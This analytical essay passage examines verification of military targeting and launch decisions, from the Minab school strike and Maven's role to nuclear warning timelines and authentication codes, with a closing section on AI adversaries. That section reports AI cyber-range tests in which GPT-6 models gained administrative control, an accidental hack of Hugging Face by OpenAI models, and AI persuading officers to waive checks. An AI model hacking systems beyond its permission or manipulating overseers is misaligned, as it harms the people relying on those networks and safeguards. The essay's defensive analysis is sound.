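| 2019 | An intelligence analyst records changes at the site in a system separate from the main targeting database |
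| February 2026 | The main database still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field. Either the images were older than reported, or nobody recognized what they showed.

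The military also had a chance to correct the entry. Three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had passed over repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalize targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

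American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that scale, even a very good database is dangerous unless each site is checked again. If only one entry in 1,000 wrongly listed a civilian building as military, a campaign of 1,000 strikes would hit one such building on average.

AI's role is hard to establish and easy to exaggerate. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Air Force Times, Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. However, The New Indian Express stresses in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The head of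 US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said humans kept the final authority.

In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Bloomberg's sources later said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. The two accounts are compatible. People failed to check the entry, some of them partly because they thought the software would. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

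More data inputs help only if they bear on the question at hand. Maven combines more than 150, which may have looked like source diversity. According to the officials, however, the site's status as a military target came from one outdated classification, and the analyst's 2019 note, which might have contradicted it, was in a system that did not feed the main database.

Outside observers did better after the strike than before it. On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had done it. The next day, according to ProPublica, the open-source investigations group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Within days, a US official confirmed that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). An official told the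 Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, so the observers told the public something that parts of the government already knew.

The account of the causes still depends largely on anonymous officials. Egypt Independent reported that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

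The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This check costs little and might well have caught the error at Minab. It is less reliable against an adversary, because members of the public can suggest changes to online maps, and someone could label a barracks as a school. Palantir has since built tools that review the underlying intelligence again for inconsistencies. These tools will help most if they can use evidence from outside the database that contains the error.

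### Why does a single observer lose to the machine?

Automation bias takes the form of errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The failure that officials describe at Minab was mainly an error of omission. The simulated drone mission and the West Point experiment mentioned earlier both tested what people do with a machine's advice, so their findings may not apply when the machine gives none.

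Those experiments cast doubt on one common remedy, having people reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. Participants in the drone simulation answered first and still often deferred to the robot, although an operator with a patrol's report has better grounds for holding firm than participants who had only a faint memory of a picture. The West Point results give training somewhat more support, although the comparison with civilians cannot separate the effect of training from the kind of person who enters a military academy. *Bias Vs. Bots*, an article on training officers for cognitive warfare, calls for teaching them methods that strengthen their resistance to cognitive attacks, but it reports no experiment.

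On-screen warnings, another possible remedy, reportedly failed at Minab. People under pressure can dismiss a warning that the data are old. A rule that keeps a target off the strike list until someone has looked at a recent image is harder to ignore. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) treats the Minab strike as an example of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence.

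Sometimes an operator discounts an observer because of a reasonable calculation with the wrong starting point. Suppose that the drone's software identifies a launcher, and a patrol near the road reports a farm truck. The patrol is right 19 times in 20, whichever vehicle is there. How far its report should change the operator's mind depends on how sure the operator was beforehand:

| Confidence in the launcher before the report | Confidence after the report |
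|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99% | 84% |
| 90% | 32% |

If the software has been right 99 times in 100, an operator may start at 99% and still think a launcher likely after hearing from the patrol. But that record comes from unfalsified data. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that someone has falsified the feed to show a launcher that isn't there, the operator should start at about 90%, and the same report makes a farm truck the more likely explanation. An operator who ignores this possibility will tend to overrule the observer when the feed is falsified, which is when the observer is most needed.

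Few operators will work this out under pressure, so a force could set a rule beforehand that operators hold fire after any contradiction from a trusted observer until somebody has explained it. Even when the chance of a launcher is 84%, a strike has a 16% chance of killing a farmer. But with this rule in place, an adversary could easily protect a real launcher by sending a false report of a farm truck in the patrol's name. The patrol therefore needs to authenticate its reports, for instance with a one-time list of replies. A force can issue such a list to its own soldiers and perhaps to ceasefire monitors, but not to a stranger with a phone.

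## How much time does confirmation cost?

A rule to hold fire until somebody has explained a contradiction helps only if there is time for the explanation. Let *I* be the time from the launch of an attack to its impact. In that time the operator's side has to detect the attack (*D*), pass the warning on (*T*), decide (*N*) and act (*A*). A check that takes time *C* fits only if

*C* ≤ *I* − (*D* + *T* + *N* + *A*)

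If the right-hand side is below zero, even an operator who checks nothing will respond too late.

### Where the thirty minutes go

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out the steps for a Russian attack on the United States with intercontinental missiles:

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' plumes |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
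| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon sends it to the crews |
| 20–22 | The crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
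| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Apart from the president's deliberation, these steps take 20 minutes. Impact comes at minute 27, which leaves seven minutes to deliberate, and the radars report during that time. If the radars detect the missiles at minute 10, the president has seven minutes to consider an attack confirmed by two kinds of sensor. If they detect them at minute 15, the president has two. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, likewise gives the president two to three minutes at best.

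All these figures are approximate. Blair allows ten minutes from the decision until the last missile has left its silo. In a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. That difference alone, about three minutes, is as long as the time Lewis leaves for thought.

Checking the order takes little of the half hour. The president proves their identity with a code in about 30 seconds, and the crews need at most two minutes to authenticate the order. Checking that the attack is real takes far longer, because a radar can't detect a missile that is still below its horizon. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, points out that even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes. It suggests that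 the United States could give priority to preventing false alarms.

Getting people on the line also takes time. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, both in exercises and in real situations. The president may then have to judge the alarm without the people best placed to question it.

### Attacks that leave no time to check

A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives about ten minutes for one on a "depressed" trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual. Blair's 20 minutes for the other steps is five to ten minutes longer than these flight times, even with no time included for confirmation.

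Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the submarine missiles of the time could fly a depressed trajectory to bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometers away, but would have needed a maneuvering warhead to hit hardened targets. The shortest flights therefore threatened leaders and parked bombers more than missiles in silos.

Postol (2022), a missile specialist at MIT, estimates that Russian leaders would get seven to eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine attack, a quarter to a third of the time American leaders would get. He also infers that Russia has given up on using its satellites to watch for launches worldwide. If he is right, radar would have to provide the first warning of some attacks, with no satellite to confirm it.

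Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a ballistic missile may need as little as 300 seconds to fly between India and Pakistan. NTI puts the flight time at about seven minutes for a Pakistani missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for an Indian one to reach Islamabad. It thinks a warning would be extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile hit.

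In the fighting of May 2025, India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. According to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025), Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile might carry a nuclear warhead. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats the figure as unverified, and a politician has reasons to stress such a danger. More time on the radar would not have answered the question. A second sensor can confirm that a missile is coming, but neither radar nor infrared shows what is inside it.

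A drone that flies at 40 meters per second and comes into view two kilometers away arrives in 50 seconds. If a swarm of twenty arrives together, an operator who has to approve each shot has 2.5 seconds per drone. That is too little time to confirm each target, so any checks have to be made beforehand, such as by keeping all friendly aircraft out of a zone so that anything inside it is suspect.

A planned air strike on a fixed target leaves more time for confirmation, because the operator faces no incoming weapon and the target will not move. Any deadline comes from the attacking side's own schedule. At Minab, walls had separated the school from the military compound for about nine years before the strike.

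| Attack or decision | Time to impact | Time left for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Missile from a nearby submarine | 10 to 15 minutes | None, if the response is to launch from silos |
| Ballistic missile between India and Pakistan | 5 to 7 minutes | Probably none |
| Drone swarm two kilometers away | 50 seconds | Seconds at most |
| Planned strike on a fixed target | No incoming attack | Hours or days |

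Newer weapons are shrinking some of these time budgets. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) expect hypersonic missiles, which are fast and can maneuver, to leave less time for decisions. Blair thinks stealthy submarine-launched cruise missiles would probably go undetected until they reached their targets.

### Rules that give way to speed

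American regional commanders already accept more false missile reports in exchange for speed. This policy has the misleading name "assured" warning in the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses.

That trade-off is reasonable for people who need to take shelter, and the instruction gives shelter and similar protection as the main use of these warnings. But the warnings also support missile defense and attacks on enemy launchers, and ground stations can feed them directly into the data network that combat units share. Someone deciding whether to shoot may therefore receive a report that was good enough for sounding a siren.

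In peacetime, the operator who sends a warning message has to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may cut this to one. This requirement is separate from the two-person rule, since it covers messages rather than weapons and one person takes both actions. The second action guards against sending a message by accident. It adds no evidence about the missile, so dropping it does not directly help a forger. Dropping it saves perhaps a second per message, but makes accidental warnings more likely at a time when everyone is ready to believe them.

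The instruction also treats missing a real missile as a "mission failure", whereas after a false report the crew sends a cancellation and explains the error on a conference call. Crews who know this will tend to report when in doubt.

### How sure is sure enough?

An operator who does have time still needs to know when to stop checking. Let *W* be the loss from firing on a false alarm, *L* the loss from holding fire in a real attack, and *p* the probability that the attack is real. Firing then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire has one of *pL*. Firing is the better choice only if

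*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If failing to shelter from a real attack is 99 times as bad as sheltering for nothing, people should shelter whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. The unanimous alarm that was real only 9% of the time would therefore be a good reason to shelter but a poor reason to fire.

For nuclear weapons, *L* is only the damage that holding fire adds, because the incoming warheads will explode whether or not the president launches. *W* is far larger, because a launch on a false alarm kills people in the other country and probably provokes the attack that the alarm wrongly reported. The threshold should therefore be far above 50%, unless launching at once would prevent a great deal of further damage.

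Chambers and colleagues describe the same two errors, launching on a false warning and failing to launch in time when launching would have helped. They think the chance of a massive launch with no real threat is extremely low, partly because staff caught every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. The formula works without agreement on that chance, but the operator's superiors need to settle *W* and *L* in advance, since nobody will weigh them well in two minutes.

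### When is a ten-minute check worth the wait?

Suppose the operator in the drone case still thinks a launcher 84% likely after a patrol has reported a farm truck. Let *W* and *L* both be 100. The threshold is 50%, so an operator who had to choose now should strike, with an expected loss of 0.16 × 100 = 16. A second patrol, however, can settle the matter for certain in ten minutes. Waiting does harm only if the launcher is real and fires in the meantime:

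| Chance that a real launcher fires within ten minutes | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from striking now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.2 | 16 | Wait |
| 60% | 0.84 × 0.60 × 100 = 50.4 | 16 | Strike |

The two choices are equally good when that chance is about 19%. A less reliable patrol would make waiting less attractive, because some loss would remain after its report.

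The operator usually learns the deadline from the same screen as the target. An adversary who wants the operator to strike can show the launcher already raising its missile, which moves the operator from the first row of the table to the second even though nothing has changed on the road. The operator therefore needs independent evidence for the deadline as well as for the target.

### Taking the blow and answering later

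A force that can survive an attack and respond afterwards has a smaller *L*, because holding fire no longer means giving up the response. If *W* is 1,000 and survival cuts *L* from 1,000 to 10, the threshold rises from 50% to 99%. Waiting also brings better evidence, because a false attack will have produced no explosions after half an hour, and a forged screen cannot change what happens on the ground.

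The United States has at least part of such a force in its submarines, which are very hard to find on patrol. Chambers and colleagues expect strong pressure to launch missiles from silos only if a massive attack seemed likely to succeed, a case they call extremely unlikely. A critique from the Carter administration quoted by the National Security Archive said the president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

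In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) propose building this into the rules. They take up "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once headed NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a delayed response and cancel it if the warning proved false. If a real attack killed the president or cut communications, the forces would still carry out the order. In the version the Carnegie Endowment (2019) published, the delay is a few hours, and the response comes from submarines, bombers that took off at once and any surviving land-based missiles.

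With a delayed order that can be cancelled, a president no longer has to choose between an irrevocable launch and doing nothing. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, wait for the delayed order and then block the cancellation. They answer that a false attack destroys nothing, so the president would have other ways to reach the forces and hours in which to try them. This is a good answer against an adversary at access level 1 or 2. Even at level 3, blocking every route to every submarine, bomber and silo for hours is much harder than jamming one line for two minutes.

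Another weakness of the proposal is that an attacker could forge a cancellation to stop the response to a real attack. The cancellation therefore needs authentication as strong as that of the launch order. To guard against a blocked cancellation, crews could also be ordered to respond only if there is evidence of a nuclear explosion. American satellites carry detectors for this, and Hayes describes a reporting path dedicated to them.

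People who want to keep the option of a prompt launch raise several objections. In War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams reply to Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp's proposal to drop that option. They argue mainly that it supports deterrence, because Russia has to commit a large force at the start as long as the silos might be empty when the warheads arrive. If Russia knew that the missiles would stay put, it could fire, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and fire again. Lowther and Williams also warn that bombers and submarines in port might be lost early, so the country would absorb more damage than Montoya and Kemp assume.

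The deterrence argument is serious because the W/(W+L) rule takes the probability of an attack as given, and a policy of waiting might raise that probability. But the argument applies mostly to taking the missiles off alert. Winnefeld's delayed order was an additional option, and if the missiles stay ready, an attacker still can't count on finding them in their silos. The objection applies more to Falcone and colleagues, who would have the government abandon its present posture.

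How many missiles would survive an attack is also in dispute. Falcone and colleagues cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of silo-based missiles survive. Lowther and Williams cite Montoya and Kemp's estimate that at least 100 of 400 would, and possibly 200. Either number, together with the submarines at sea, would permit a devastating response.

Lowther and Williams add, correctly, that redundancy caught every past error. That record is reassuring about accidents, but it is weak evidence that redundancy would stop an adversary who has studied it. Chambers and colleagues also want to keep the option of prompt launch, but they recommend making the forces and their communications more survivable so that a president feels less pressure to use it. Lowther and Williams agree that a force able to survive a first strike would be sounder than one that depends on immediate launch, although they think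 it would require mobile missiles, more hardened sites and dispersed bombers.

### Blocking the second channel

Confirmation can be unavailable as well as slow, because an adversary who can't forge the second channel may still be able to block it. Blocking is usually easier because it takes only noise, whereas forging a commander's reply takes a convincing voice, the right code and a plausible answer.

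On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A flood of bogus calls tied up telephone lines, so customers had trouble reporting the outage. The intruders also disabled equipment that the companies needed to close the breakers remotely, so staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours.

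The customers served as the companies' independent observers, and the intruders could silence them by blocking their calls, without imitating or corrupting anyone. The blockage probably mattered little in this case, because some of the control-room staff could watch the breakers opening on their own screens. If the intruders had also replayed normal readings, as the earlier version of Stuxnet did, customers' calls would have been the quickest way to learn of the outage. The recovery depended on a different kind of separation, switches that people could work by hand.

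An adversary doesn't have to block a report completely. If a president has only two minutes left after the radar report is due, delaying it by three minutes has the same effect as blocking it. The instruction that Hayes analyses requires regional warning crews to report any loss of capability that lasts, or looks likely to last, more than two minutes. That threshold is strict for routine maintenance, but it may be loose enough for an adversary who needs a short gap at the right moment.

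Silence is also hard to interpret. If the channel fails just as an alarm arrives, the operator can reasonably suspect an adversary, who could be launching a real attack or faking one. Lowther and Williams expect a real Russian attack to begin with attempts to blind warning satellites and disrupt command. Someone faking an attack would want the same disruption, to prevent the operator from checking. If both kinds of adversary are equally likely to block the channel, silence makes hostile action more likely but doesn't change the odds between a real attack and a fake one. In the regional system, silence does not even show hostile action, because under the instruction, the warning center should expect no reply from some participants in real events.

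### Hold or proceed?

Someone has to decide beforehand whether an operator holds or proceeds by default when confirmation fails. Holding helps an adversary who wants to delay action, while proceeding helps one who wants the operator to act on false data.

| Default without confirmation | Who can exploit it | What the adversary has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | An attacker who wants to meet no response | Block the channel and carry out a real attack |
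| Proceed | Anyone who wants to provoke a strike | Forge an alarm and block the channel |

More adversaries can exploit a default of proceeding than a default of holding, because the first takes only access to the network and the second takes real weapons. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to hide an attack, and a weaker state or a terrorist group to fake one, perhaps to start a war between two other powers. Their argument rests on incentives rather than evidence, but it favors holding wherever the force can survive to respond later, because a nuclear power that exploits a hold still faces retaliation, while a group that provokes a war between others may never be identified.

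In close defense, however, waiting for confirmation may be the greater risk. A ship's crew who hold fire whenever someone jams their radio could lose the ship to an attacker with one jammer and one missile, so it may be safer to let a gun fire without confirmation at anything that enters a closed zone. The same default would be reckless for a missile aimed at a truck on a public road, because the operator loses little by waiting and a mistaken strike could kill a civilian.

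A third option is to take a reversible step. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved Positive Control, a system in which armed bombers could take off on a warning and orbit, but would return home unless they received a further order to go on to their targets. This protected the bombers from destruction on the ground without committing anyone to an attack. Missiles allow no such step, because nobody can call them back. Reversible measures can still set off an alert on the other side, a risk that journalists raised in 1980.

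No default satisfies both halves of what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement for nuclear weapons, which is that they must always work when authorized and never otherwise. Adding channels means operators have to choose between the two less often, but it doesn't eliminate the choice.

### Staff, drills and refused orders

Confirmation requires staff and equipment even on quiet days. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that is 4.2 people before leave, illness and training, so a post needs at least five in practice, or at least ten if two people must be on duty at once. A patrol that can reach the road within ten minutes also needs vehicles and fuel, and its members have to accept the danger of being there.

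Separate equipment costs more than shared equipment, so someone will always propose merging it. Cortino and Murphy list six new American infrared warning satellites in development, with the first launch already delayed, and report cost overruns and delays across the modernization program. They also note that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications towards internet-like networks. These may be faster and cheaper to run, but if they replace the old direct lines, operators will lose the kind of separate route that showed the November 1979 attack warning was false.

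Drills take little time by comparison, but the people who most need them get the fewest. Military crews practise constantly, while Chambers and colleagues found that most senior officials likely to advise a president have had minimal exposure to the process. They suggest yearly exercises but warn that an official who attends only one may rely too heavily on it in a real crisis. Drills can also create the danger they are meant to reduce. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

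The least visible harm from confirmation is that operators refuse some genuine orders. Suppose a force sends 10,000 genuine orders a year and an adversary sends two forged ones. If the check stops both forgeries but wrongly rejects 1% of genuine orders, operators refuse 100 real orders to stop two false ones. The check is worthwhile only if obeying a forged order does at least 50 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one. That may easily be true of a release order but probably isn't true of an order to move a fuel truck, so a force should save its strictest checks for the few orders that can kill people.

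A second attempt helps a great deal when there is time for one. If each attempt fails independently, only about one of those 10,000 genuine orders fails twice. The failures aren't independent if jamming spoils both attempts, or if the operator has learned to distrust the commander's real voice. Repeating the check also takes time. A two-minute delay is a nuisance before a planned air strike, but in Blair's timeline it could use up all the time the president has left.

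## Do these measures hold against an AI adversary?

As far as anyone knows, people were behind the false readings at Natanz and the fake colleagues at Arup. People tire, make mistakes and can work on only a few channels at once. An AI adversary might be a program that a hostile state or a criminal group aims at the operator's network. It might also be software already on that network, such as the program that labels targets, which would start at access level 2 without breaking in. An attack can also be unintended, as in July 2026, when OpenAI models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, by accident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

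### Costs that intelligence does not lower

The argument that these defenses hold is that defeating them takes local physical action, which a remote adversary cannot avoid however intelligent it is. Someone has to put a false echo in front of a radar's antenna to falsify what it receives, or park a decoy on the road to change what a patrol sees. A switch with no data connection stays open until someone at the site closes it.

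For secrets kept off the network, mathematics can prove the point. An ordinary message authentication code is safe only as long as nobody finds a quick way to calculate it without the key, and a very capable AI might find one. A simpler code avoids this risk. Both sides hold the same printed list of random numbers and use each line once. To send order number *m*, the commander adds a reply *r*:

*r* = (*a* × *m* + *b*) mod *p*

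Here *a* and *b* are the secret numbers on the next unused line, *p* is a prime number that anyone may know, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. All the other numbers are below *p*.

Suppose *p* is 101, *a* is 37 and *b* is 58. If "hold" is order 12, the sum is 502 and the reply is 98. An adversary who intercepts this message wants to send "release", order 13, in its place. The correct reply would be 34, but the adversary can't work that out, because every possible value of *a* fits the intercepted message equally well and each one gives a different reply for order 13. A guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a prime just above a million, the chance falls below one in a million, and neither a faster computer nor better mathematics improves it.

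The proof covers only the arithmetic. Somebody still has to print the lists and carry them, and using the same line for two different orders reveals both secret numbers.

The other argument for the defenses is that one surviving honest source can expose a deception. Suppose a human intruder has a 1 in 10 chance of falsifying each of three networked feeds, and a 1 in 100 chance of putting a convincing decoy in front of a patrol. An AI raises the chance for each feed to 9 in 10 but does no better on the road. If the chances are independent, the results are:

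| Sources the operator has | Human deceives them all | AI deceives them all |
|---|---|---|
| Three networked feeds | 1 in 1,000 | 73% |
| Three networked feeds and a patrol | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. An adversary can never deceive all the sources at once more often than it deceives the hardest one to fool. The patrol still protects the operator from the AI, while the three feeds have lost nearly all their value.

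But an accurate source helps only if the operator believes it. The Aeroperú captain had a working radio altimeter but trusted the more numerous false readings from other instruments. According to the company, planners in the NATO experiment set aside accurate reports in favor of one fabricated video. A force therefore has to decide in advance which source can override the others, because a capable forger will make sure the accurate one is outnumbered.

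### What does a better forger gain?

The first argument that these defenses fail is that an AI can make its forgeries consistent with each other. A human who forges a video, a radar track and a map position has to make them match, and small mismatches give many forgeries away, whereas an AI can generate all three from one invented scene.

Physical laws still limit what an AI adversary can invent. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, using six years of data from Melbourne's pedestrian counters. Their simulated adversary had complete knowledge of the monitoring software and chose false counts that would distort the estimate of foot traffic as much as possible without raising an alarm. The software relied on the law that people who walk into a junction must walk out again, apart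 from those who enter or leave a building, a station or a car park.

The law reduced the worst distortion by 54% when one counter was falsified, but by only 19% when a third of them were. When a graph based on distance replaced the street map, the reduction fell to 9%, so most of the benefit came from the law itself.

Only 1.18% of Melbourne's walkable street segments have a counter, so a forger has far more room there than in a few square miles covered by several radars. The trend still works against an operator who relies on cross-checks. At access level 2, the adversary can replace every reading with a coherent scene that breaks no physical law. A secret test signal couldn't help in Melbourne, because nobody can command a pedestrian counter. It couldn't help with missile warning either, because the defender can't change an incoming missile's path to see whether the readings respond.

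An AI with access to an office's messages can also learn its procedures, including who approves what, whom the staff call when in doubt, and how the commander phrases an order. A human spy could do this too, but an AI can read and retain every message. Cryptographers have long handled this problem by assuming that the enemy knows the whole system except the key. A one-time list is secure under that assumption because past replies don't reveal the next one, but a private question about last week's conversation is not, because the intruder may know the answer. Patrols that leave at random times are also harder to plan around than patrols that leave on the hour.

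Persuasion is a more serious problem, because an adversary who talks someone out of making a check doesn't have to defeat it. Suppose twenty people can each waive a check, and an AI has a 1 in 20 chance of persuading any one of them. If it approaches all twenty, it will persuade at least one about 64% of the time. If two particular people must both agree, and they judge independently, the chance is 1 in 400. The best defense is to let as few people as possible waive a check. The 1 in 20 is only an illustration, because nobody has good figures for how easily an AI could persuade trained officers on duty.

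An AI could also act in the physical world through people it pays or deceives, as intelligence services do. Physical defenses are therefore less secure than the proof about printed codes might suggest. But recruiting people takes time, and each person the AI approaches may report it.

An adversary can also prepare for months, and a force may not notice until the day of the attack. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adversary can compromise sensors before they are installed. The Melbourne method depends on past data that nobody has falsified, and Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who gains access to the archive can defeat the detector before it runs. Buying sensors from different makers reduces the first risk, and keeping a copy of old data offline reduces the second, but neither helps if the adversary acts before the measure is in place.

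If the operator asks for a second drone's view, an AI at level 2 can invent one almost immediately, but it can't invent the report of a patrol that returns in person. Acting a thousand times faster doesn't help the adversary defeat a check whose answer it never handles, provided that the operator can wait for the answer.

### How capable are AI attackers now?

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Most of the attention has gone to Artex, one of several programs that let AI agents run an attack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Companies and agencies built these programs to test their own defenses. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. The NCSC found that the weaknesses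 they exploited were not new, and said that established good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Detection is a bigger problem for attackers who falsify data than for those who steal it, because false data have to go unnoticed until the operator has acted, whereas a thief may not care if the victim notices the next day. The NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter.

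A week later, a laboratory test gave stronger evidence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers three OpenAI models that tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Security specialists had hardened the network, and its designers had not planted a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the results:

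| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that ran to completion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. The change from one generation to the next is far too large to be due to chance. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior that had not appeared on any of the institute's earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

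Control of the administrative accounts is close to access level 2, so the test suggests that an adversary may soon reach that level cheaply. But the test had major limitations. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a standard Windows protection was off. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than the testers had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, told organizations not to read the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

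The test also ended once a model had the administrator's credentials. No model had to forge a picture, keep several feeds consistent for hours or deceive anyone. The test is therefore evidence about how an adversary reaches level 2, but not about what it could do there. The institute also cautions that a network with no cloud services is unusual for a company. This caveat may matter less to armed forces, because a closed military network may well have none.

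The November report found no new techniques but the December test did, probably because they covered different models. The NCSC was describing what criminals and states do with cheap, easily obtained models, while the institute tested two of the strongest available. That gap may not last. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as expecting open models, which anyone can download, to have comparable skills during 2027. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, he writes that the progress of frontier models, the most capable ones, changes the risk calculation for every organization. An armed force that buys equipment for the next twenty years should assume that its adversary can start from level 2.

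### Could an AI forge an authenticated order?

An adversary that breaks into a network still lacks a valid code for an order, but it might be able to forge one if it can break the mathematics behind the code. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they see no immediate threat to the public. Researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, according to the Greek text of the statement in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*.

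The companies have withheld their methods and not publicly named the affected systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says the discoveries affect some systems in current use, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). These accounts can both be true, because an encryption method can be weaker than people thought and still too hard for most attackers to break.

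The weaknesses may affect digital signatures as well as encryption. The companies and the government want a faster move to post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and replace existing public-key methods, in which one key is secret and the other is public. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the new standards rest on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the existing public-key methods, where the same mathematics often serves for both encryption and signatures.

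A commander signs an order with a secret key, and every post checks the signature with the matching public key. An adversary who could calculate a valid signature could forge orders that every post would accept, without stealing the key or corrupting anybody. Signatures would also lose their advantage in the Byzantine generals problem, so a warning network would again need extra command posts to tolerate each traitor.

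The statement doesn't show that anyone can forge a military order. It doesn't mention military codes, and the companies say they are adding safeguards against using their models to develop such attacks.

Two other results show how the risk is developing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one secret key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

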